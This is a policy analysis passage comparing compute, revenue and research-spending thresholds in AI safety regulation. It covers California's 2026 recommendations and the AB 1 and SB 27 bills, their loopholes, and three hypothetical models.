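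Research spending is a better guide than revenue to who might build a dangerous model. A startup with $3 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, so a $500 million revenue threshold like California's would not cover it. A supermarket chain that does no AI research would meet the threshold.

However, spending is a very weak indicator of how dangerous any particular model is. Large companies also train many harmless models, and a small company can build on other people's work. Companies can also change which costs they report as AI research, whereas revenue has a settled definition.

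Rules that limit compute for research have a similar problem, since someone must decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a classification that experts could apply consistently and that companies could not escape by relabeling their work. They reject the simplest solution, counting everything an AI company does, because they think companies should be free to spend compute on safety and because serving outside users spreads knowledge of what models can do. But in doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

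### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

Most existing rules combine several triggers. The way a rule combines them can matter as much as the numbers it uses.

Suppose a compute test and a spending test each catch 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 80% | 10% |
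| Both tests required | 64% | 1% |
| One test is enough | 96% | 19% |

In practice, large training runs and large budgets tend to go together, so the differences would be smaller. Still, requiring both conditions mainly protects developers from unnecessary duties, while accepting either one is less likely to miss models that need review. Accepting either makes sense when the initial duty is light, such as notifying a regulator. The case for requiring both is stronger when the restrictions are burdensome.

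### California's November recommendations

The state's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* was published on November 18. The Governor of California summarizes its main recommendations:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
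- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Baseline standards for every company would not need a size threshold, so they would cover a small company with a dangerous model. A state with few evaluators would still have to decide which companies to test first. The power to cap recursive self-improvement adds another kind of trigger, based on what a company uses its models for. A company could not avoid such a rule by training more efficiently, but officials would need a clear view of its internal research to enforce it.

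On December 7, California lawmakers introduced two bills that, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, would put these recommendations into effect and in places go beyond them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, lower its model threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, place evaluators inside companies, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

The other bill is Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker and state Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it together, and that the legislature begins its main work on January 4.

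Congress could block parts of both bills. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, but nobody has formally introduced it.

### How SB 27 combines spending and compute

SB 27 applies its strictest rules to a "very large frontier developer". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that such a company must have both spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

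The spending condition is the main reason smaller companies are excluded, since a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs less than a hundredth of the spending threshold.

From April 1, 2027, the bill would limit the percentage of their compute that covered companies could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. Companies would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's parameters before using it to automate that research. During the wait, they could continue to train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

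SB 27 would also require covered companies to publish reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and how much employees say AI helps them. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could set other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Company size and compute would thus determine which companies must disclose information and face direct limits on research, as well as which ones officials should watch.

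Lifland and his co-authors, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, strongly support it. Their main objection is that both restrictions exempt models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less. They think a new model below that threshold could already be better than the older, larger models that would be available under a wait of several months.

Ordinary efficiency gains only partly support this objection. If methods improve tenfold a year, a new 10²⁵ FLOP model matches one trained with about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP six months earlier. At threefold a year, it matches one trained with only about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The objection is therefore strongest if the best older models were fairly small, or if the company can train the new one on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes the first possibility realistic. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

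They also worry that companies could avoid falling under the definition at all, because only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward the $1 billion. A company with a $3 billion research budget could do most of its work on smaller models and stay below the spending threshold. It could also leave research to startups, which could use its newest models without waiting and later share what they learn.

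The compute cap has its own loophole, since each company may choose how to count operations. Suppose a company has two equal groups of chips, and its method counts four times as many operations for the second group as for the first. If the company does all its research on the first group, it reports that research uses 20 percent of its compute, although research uses half its chips. The bill does not require independent checks of these reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

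### Three models compared

Three invented models show how differently these triggers work.

The first is an efficient frontier model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer has $10 billion in revenue and spends $5 billion a year on frontier research. The model's capabilities are close to a dangerous level in several fields.

The second model has 10 billion parameters. A startup with $30 million in revenue used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train it on 5 trillion tokens generated by a much larger model. It is mediocre at most things but nearly as good as the larger model at helping with biological weapons.

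The third model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has no dangerous abilities. Its developer, a telephone company with $20 billion in revenue and a $400 million AI research budget, used outdated methods, so the model is no better than one a leading developer could train with 10²⁵ FLOP.

For this comparison, the loss limit and the general capability threshold are set just below the level of the best current models.

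| Trigger | When it is known | Efficient frontier model | Small model taught by a larger one | Large, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Before training | No | No | Yes |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Before training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss limit | Predicted before training, measured after pretraining | Yes | No | No |
| General capability score | After training | Yes | No | No |
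| Dangerous-capability evaluation | After training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Before training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Before training | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53's main duties: 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Before training | No | No | Yes |
| SB 27's limits: 10²⁵ FLOP and $1 billion in spending | Before training | Yes | No | No |

SB 53's main duties apply only to the harmless model. Lowering its compute threshold to 10²⁵, as AB 1 proposes, would add the frontier model but not the small one. SB 27 covers the frontier developer and excludes the telephone company, but it also misses the startup.

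Only the dangerous-capability evaluation gives the right result for all three, and nothing else in the table would lead anyone to run it on the startup's model. The company that owns the larger model has the best chance of noticing what the startup is doing. At $1 per million tokens, 5 trillion tokens would cost the startup $5 million, which is enough for the company to ask what they are for. A law could require companies to report such purchases, although a startup could split its order among many accounts or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

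If the frontier developer had made the small model itself, SB 27 would cover the company but exempt the model from the waiting period, because training it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Without that exemption, the waiting period would apply to the model. The startup would still be too small for the bill to cover, so covering its model would require a separate rule that developers test for dangerous biological abilities, whatever their budget.
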